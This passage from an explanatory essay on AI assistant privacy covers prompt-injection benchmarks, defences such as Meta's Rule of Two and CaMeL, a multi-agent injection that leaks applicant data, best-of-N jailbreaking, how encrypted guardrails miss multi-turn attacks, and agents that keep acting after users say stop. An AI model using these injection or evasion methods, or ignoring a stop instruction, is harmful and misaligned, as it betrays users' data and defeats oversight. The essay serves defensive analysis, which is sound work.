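| PromptArmor: office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor: office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor: office tasks | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |

The known attacks came from public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across several models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other companies, most of which failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Five of the 7,124 single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. That is a very low rate, but an attacker can easily email many people. If every inbox were like one of these tests and the attempts were independent, an attacker who wrote to 1,000 users would have about an even chance of fooling at least one agent.

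The adaptive attacks came from an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with each attempt. The results still show that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool, because the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in only 0.3% of attempts and 7 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

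PromptArmor found that 34.9% of attacks succeeded across the 21 models it first tested, and 91.4% succeeded against Grok 4.5. It sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in high numbers, as Anthropic does in low ones. Its margins of error are also wide, at 2.2 percentage points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon. Still, the gap between 1.0% for one Claude model and 10.0% for its successor probably has more to do with the attacks than with the models. A low rate against attacks that developers already know is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models scored near the maximum on the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to invent new attacks.

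Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of prompt injections, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the detector misses it, which is a good reason to look for defences that limit the damage after an injection has fooled the model.

### Giving up one of the three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

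- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule is slightly broader than Willison's trifecta because "change state" also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

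The dinner assistant could follow the rule in several ways. It could give up [A] and read only messages from trusted contacts, but it couldn't then browse restaurants' web pages. It could give up [B], but the user would then have to read the old messages and type in the free dates and the allergy. Or it could keep both and restrict [C], as Meta suggests for a travel assistant. The user would confirm every booking, and the assistant would open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. It couldn't compose an address itself, because an attacker could use that address to carry stolen data, as the EchoLeak attack did.

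An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. For example, it could collect restaurant menus and opening hours from the web before it has any private data, then disconnect permanently and read the user's messages to choose a restaurant. The user would make the booking, since the agent would be offline.

Confirmation requires attention, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Users who are asked about every message soon get used to tapping "yes". Approval also works badly for agents that run in the background, because nobody is waiting to answer. The rule doesn't prevent lesser harms either, such as a restaurant's hidden text misleading the assistant into treating the menu as safe for Mike.

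### Blocking the way out

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that mainly restricts outside communication. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, disables the agent and Deep Research features, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from reaching live services or making changes when doing so would conflict with its protections. Because browsing uses saved pages, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by rewording an instruction.

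When the setting reached personal accounts in June, Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me". The setting fits his analysis because it blocks most of the ways data could be sent out, while largely preserving the model's access to private data and untrusted text.

The dinner assistant would lose most of its usefulness. It could suggest restaurants from saved pages, but it couldn't check whether they had a table on Thursday or book one. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and intends it for people and organisations with sensitive data.

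Even then, OpenAI says that an injection in a saved page or an uploaded file can distort an answer, and that data might still escape through enabled apps or a new technique. In company accounts, administrators decide which apps stay on, and OpenAI advises them against any write action whose effects an outsider might see. The setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't hide anything from OpenAI or change whether OpenAI may train on the conversation. A user who wants protection from both strangers and the provider needs private inference as well.

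### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A system called CaMeL is meant to let an agent keep all three abilities. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that sets out the whole plan. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools.

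For the dinner, the program might look like this:

1. Fetch the guests' messages.
2. Have the quarantined model list the food allergies they mention.
3. Search for restaurants near the office with a table for six on Thursday, and fetch their menus.
4. Have the quarantined model pick a restaurant that suits the allergies.
5. Book a table there for six.

Suppose one restaurant's page contains an instruction to forward the guests' messages to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the page in step 4, and the instruction may affect its output, but the model can only return text. The program has no step that forwards messages, and that text can't add one. The injected instruction could still make the assistant choose the wrong restaurant.

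An attacker might also corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses. If the plan included sending the guest list to an address found in an email, the attacker could supply their own address in a false email. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and checks the values against security policies before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which restricts a whole program. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an injected instruction from making the agent send secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from.

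The same records could limit what an honest agent discloses. A policy forbidding search queries that depend on private messages would keep Mike's allergy from the search operator, and the five-step plan already satisfies it. The policy would also restrict an agent whose designer wanted detailed queries, as long as someone other than the designer wrote the policy and controlled the interpreter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used no security policies, so their results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Across 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against treating this as immunity, because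 adaptive attackers in larger tests have broken every frontier model tested.

CaMeL also made agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the share that agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code before seeing the data, so the format of every tool's output must be specified in advance. The program also can't adapt to unexpected information, including genuine requests, which CaMeL treats the same way as malicious ones. If a guest's message says that Thursday no longer works and suggests Friday, a person would change the plan, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already provided for it.

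CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give each other instructions. In one experiment with three agents, all using CaMeL, the user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent then put the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction, and its program emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every attack that still succeeded in the larger test worked this way.

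To prevent such attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues give agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the share of tasks completed by the two strongest models fell by only another 0.85 percentage points. But both agents have to follow the protocol, and a dinner assistant can't make a restaurant's booking agent use it.

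### Does Siri work this way?

Green wrote about agents in response to Apple's plans for its voice assistant, Siri. In a comment under the post, a reader disputes some of its assumptions. According to the reader, software on the phone coordinates each request and calls on cloud models only when it needs them. The reader also says that general knowledge comes from an index Apple builds in advance by collecting web pages, and that neither the models on the phone nor those in the cloud can reach the public internet.

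The commenter gave no sources, attributed the details to a private press briefing and was still waiting for a white paper from Apple. Apple's 2024 description of Private Cloud Compute partly supports the claim about coordination. In that description, the phone assembles each request, including the prompt and the choice of model, and encrypts it for servers it has verified. But the description is two years older than the version of Siri in question, so it can't confirm the claims about the index or internet access.

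If the comment is right, Siri's models would send no queries to outside search engines while planning the dinner. Apple would then both design the agent and run the search, the combination that worries Green, unless the lookup also happens under private inference. Strangers would still write the emails, texts and indexed web pages that Siri reads. Siri would also still have to book the table, which the commenter guesses it would do through apps on the phone. The commenter doesn't know whether using apps this way would resist injected instructions.

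A model with no internet access can't leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server, as Copilot did. It could still leak data through a text message or a calendar invitation if Siri may send one without asking the user. If the phone coordinates the work, it handles each message and booking before it leaves, so it could show the user exactly what it is about to send and to whom.

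## Safety monitoring and government demands

An inference provider that can't read prompts can't review them for misuse itself. It can run a reviewing program inside the protected system, but if that program does more than block requests, it has to report something to the provider. Any report gives the provider information about somebody's prompt, which private inference was meant to prevent.

### Misuse spread over many requests

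A filter that judges each request separately can miss a determined attacker, because a single refused request looks unremarkable and the attack is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one answer.

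An attacker can also split a task into parts that look harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation alone could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

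Some of this monitoring protects the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep acting after their user has told them to stop.

To compare requests, a system has to store some information about them and link related ones. Several privacy measures deliberately prevent this. *OpenPcc* erases each request's working data, and relays with anonymous tokens keep the provider from linking requests to an account. To stop best-of-N attacks, a service would have to give up some of that protection, though perhaps not much. For example, a counter inside a TEE could block an account after fifty refusals without reporting the content of its requests.

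### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), its promise not to keep their prompts. The service governs the records used for safety review. A separate service, Private Inference, which OpenAI is testing on protected hardware, is meant to keep OpenAI out while the model runs. OpenAI didn't promise that protection when it announced Private Safety Processing, so an intruder on the inference server might still read the cardiology letter.

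The consultancy Convective describes OpenAI's implementation guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives roughly this sequence for a hospital that sends the letter:

1. OpenAI's automated filters check the exchange by itself.
2. If a filter refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
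3. The system writes the encrypted record to the hospital's own cloud storage, where it expires after 30 days. The hospital must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
5. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, and the hospital receives the full alert.
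6. OpenAI decides whether to take action. The hospital can investigate using its own records, and can choose to share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Because of the sampling, a letter can be recorded even if no filter flagged it. OpenAI keeps no copy of the text, but the hospital now has to protect up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges.

Convective says that when customer-managed keys are switched on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. The reviewing software still has to read the text, however. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping employees from seeing data is different from keeping the company's systems from seeing it. It was written before OpenAI's promised white paper, when neither company had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit. OpenAI's developer documentation now refers to a white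 paper, but an audit would provide better evidence because the hospital has to trust software that OpenAI wrote.

The documentation also describes two less private arrangements that apply when OpenAI has withdrawn a customer's ZDR for a particular model. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag. A hospital therefore needs to know which arrangement currently applies to its account.

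### The exception for child abuse images

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a user submits them. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even under ZDR or Private Safety Processing. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they become aware of, but it doesn't require them to search for it, so OpenAI's scanning is voluntary.

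The case for scanning for child sexual abuse images is strong, because the images record serious crimes and a report can lead the police to a child who is still in danger. But classifiers make mistakes, which can have severe consequences. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged a father's photographs of his son, taken for a doctor, and closed his account. Google did not restore the account even after the police cleared him. Human review did not prevent this error, and reviewers who received an alert without the image would have had even less evidence.

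### Anthropic's retention rule and what followed

Anthropic initially chose to keep the text itself. In June it introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, which applied even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic says it is looking for campaigns such as espionage and data extortion. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, Anthropic's automated systems have flagged it. The reviewers can't alter or suppress the log of their access.

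Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. But it called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI previewed its alternative the next week.

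Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, the first model sold under the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have retained its secret questions. Anthropic reports two main objections from companies. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also operate under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents, so they wanted their own staff to review any alerts. Anthropic says these customers generally accepted the value of monitoring and objected to how it was done. That may be accurate, but Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was about to offer them a different form of monitoring.

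On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends its findings directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer needs staff to handle the alerts.

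*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pressure from businesses. The Stack emphasises that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic gave up holding the data but kept the monitoring. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a patient can't tell from the product's name which of them a hospital has switched on.

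Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. It had called retention essential in August, but it may have decided that these businesses posed less risk than other users, or that losing them would cost too much. The 30-day rule still applies to ZDR organisations without an exemption, and it now also covers Fable 5.2.

### Filtering prompts that stay encrypted

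Both companies' systems have to read the text they check. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a filter that works on homomorphically encrypted prompts. They point out that encryption also hides jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so a server could produce a harmful answer that only the attacker knows about.

The server runs a guardrail, a program that judges whether a prompt is safe, on the encrypted data. This produces an encrypted decision g, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then combines the model's answer Y with a prepared refusal R:

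response = gY + (1 − g)R + (1 − g) × noise

The user's device decrypts the answer if g is 1 and a refusal if g is 0. The server can't read g, so its operator can't tell which one it sent.

The noise is needed because encrypted comparisons are only approximate. If g came out as 0.01 for a harmful prompt, a response without noise would contain a faint copy of the forbidden answer, which the attacker could pick out after decryption. The noise hides this copy in refused answers and nearly disappears from accepted ones. An attacker might still recover the copy by sending the same prompt thousands of times and averaging the results to cancel out the random noise, but each attempt would require another slow encrypted run.

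Min and colleagues tested encrypted versions of three guardrails on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The encrypted versions made the same decision as the ordinary ones 99.7% of the time, so encryption itself caused few errors. But the guardrails offered limited protection:

| Guardrail | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | Not applicable | None |
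| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB if run separately |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks on average without lowering the success rate, so it was stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. The guardrails added no delay, because each one finished before the model had generated its 200 tokens, but they needed a second GPU. Llama Guard could instead share ciphertexts with the main model and use almost no extra memory, but this cut the number of requests the system could process together from 16 to eight.

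All three guardrails let through at least 98.5% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Such attacks resemble the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic most want to catch. The provider also never learns a guardrail's decision, so it can't count an attacker's failed attempts or close the account.

### What an investigator can establish

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and ten belong to attackers. Its software flags nine of those ten, along with one in every thousand honest accounts. The provider then gets about 1,009 alerts, of which about 1,000 concern honest users. An investigator who can read the flagged conversations can clear most of these users. An investigator who sees only "cyberattack, high severity" has to ask the customer or act on the alert alone.

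| Design | Who can read the text | What the provider's investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's software, and approved reviewers under controlled access | What the user asked and what the model answered |
| Private Safety Processing with customer storage | The customer and OpenAI's software | That the software found a certain type of risk; more only if the customer shares the text |
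| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The customer and Anthropic's software | Little about the text unless the customer shares it |
| HE-Guardrail | Only the user | Nothing about the prompt or the decision |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic's retention rule gave it enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI leaves the case with the customer and keeps only the alert. OpenAI's arrangement works well when the culprit is a thief or a disloyal employee, because the customer wants to find them. If the customer is the attacker, the provider can close the account, but the evidence is in the attacker's own storage. When an attacker uses accounts at several companies, no single customer has the full record.

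### The alert as a deliberate disclosure

A safety alert is a channel that designers build on purpose, and someone could try to use it to learn what a model has read. With five categories and three severity levels, there are 16 possible results, including no alert. Each request therefore reveals at most four bits of information through this channel, far too little to reproduce the cardiology letter.

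But even a single-bit alert can reveal a diagnosis if it means "this patient has heart failure". So what an alert reveals depends on how its categories are defined as well as how many there are. Repeated alerts about the same account also reveal more over time. A fixed list of categories is still much safer than a free-text explanation, which could quote the letter. OpenAI's alerts are narrow in this sense, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe activity.

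Even narrow alerts may discourage legitimate use. A nurse who researches overdoses or a security engineer who tests a hospital's network may avoid a service that could report them. If the provider keeps a record of alerts, that record is also sensitive. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

### Adding a category by software update

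Suppose a confidential inference service checks prompts inside a TEE and sends alerts about cyberattacks, biological weapons and child abuse. A transport authority asks the provider to add alerts about people whose medical conditions make them unfit to drive, and the provider issues an update. The next time the patient submits the cardiology letter, the phone gets the usual summary and the provider gets an alert with the patient's account number and "unfit to drive, medium".

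The TEE has worked correctly, and the provider's staff have not read the letter. Whether anyone notices the change depends on where the provider put the list of categories:

- **In the measured program.** The program's measurement changes, so the provider has to enter the new version in the public log, where reviewers can find the added category.
- **In a settings file loaded after start-up.** If the measurement doesn't cover the file, it stays the same, and the phone connects as before. The classifier may be a language model that follows written rules, in which case the update could be a single sentence.
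- **In the classifier's weights.** The provider could keep three categories but retrain the classifier to treat unfit drivers as a "serious threat to life". A published hash of the weights would reveal that something had changed, but not what.

A careful designer would therefore put the alert format and the written rules in the measured program, publish both, and allow time for review before an update takes effect. The provider would also need to let outsiders test new classifier weights. The phone could show the user every alert before or after sending it, but this would help attackers learn what triggers one.

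The main argument against such a review period is that a provider may need to change its rules within hours if criminals find a new way to misuse a model. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges for private safety systems. A provider could allow emergency rules that expire after a few days unless it publishes them. Users would then know that such rules were possible and could eventually inspect any that lasted.

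### Orders for records

A court can only order a company to hand over data it has. In 2025, during the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers using zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never kept their data.

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards create records that would not exist under simple ZDR. If a hospital stores these records, a court or the police may be able to demand them from the hospital, even if the AI company can't read them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain them. If private inference retains no records, a government would have to order a change to the system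 instead of demanding records.

### Apple's abandoned photo scanner

In August 2021, Apple announced a scanner that would run on iPhones and compare photos bound for iCloud with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 photos matched. Its staff could then view low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the user.

Apple limited who could change the list. A fingerprint had to come from at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and users would be able to check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. Apple also promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for other material. Critics replied that once the scanner existed, a law could compel Apple to search for such material. Researchers soon produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints, although the threshold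 and the human review would have caught some false matches.

Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained to a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance, which had been its critics' main argument. Some child-safety campaigners still think Apple made the wrong choice, because abuse images in its storage are now harder to find.

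Apple's scanner could recognise only copies of images on its list, or images with very similar fingerprints. A language model can look for anything someone can describe, including political opinions and plans to attend a protest. An assistant that already reads its user's messages would therefore need much less modification to monitor them than a phone did in 2021.

### British capability notices

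Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company normally can't reveal that it exists. Whether the Act covers a private inference provider would depend partly on whether its service counts as a telecommunications service, which the Act defines broadly.

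In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups worldwide. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the order. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice, limited to British users. Because of the secrecy rules, the public often can't tell from official statements whether a notice is in force.

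A public log of measurements would make a secret order hard to keep secret, because the measurement of a program altered to copy the cardiology letter would have to appear in the log. The government might instead ask for a change that the measurement doesn't cover, such as a new alert rule. It could also order the app's developer to issue a version with weaker checks. With encrypted computation, the app is the obvious target, because it holds the key and sees the letter before encryption.

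### Whose purposes an assistant serves

Green points out that a helpful agent and a government informant differ mostly in their prompting, so complying with a government order might take very little engineering. A government could make a service add one sentence to its assistant's standing instructions, telling the assistant to report any message about a certain subject. The assistant would still answer the patient's questions, and the server still could not show the letter to its operator. If the service published its instructions and attested to them, researchers could find the sentence. Otherwise, if the service already had an alert channel for safety, the report would look like ordinary traffic.

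Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How to Think about End-to-End Encryption and AI*, propose a stricter standard for messaging apps that promise only the sender and recipient can read a message. They recommend processing these messages on the user's own device where possible. If an app sends them elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content, and the system should use it only to fulfil the user's request. They also recommend that AI features in these apps stay off until the user turns them on. By this standard, an alert to the provider or the police would break the promise even if it named only a category of content, because the system would have used the message for someone else's purpose.

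The standard is harder to apply to a general AI service. A messaging company only carries what its users write, whereas an AI provider may supply working attack code or instructions for making a weapon. That gives the provider a much stronger reason to monitor requests for dangerous help. It doesn't justify searching the private letters and messages that people ask an assistant to summarise, since the model adds no dangerous capability there.
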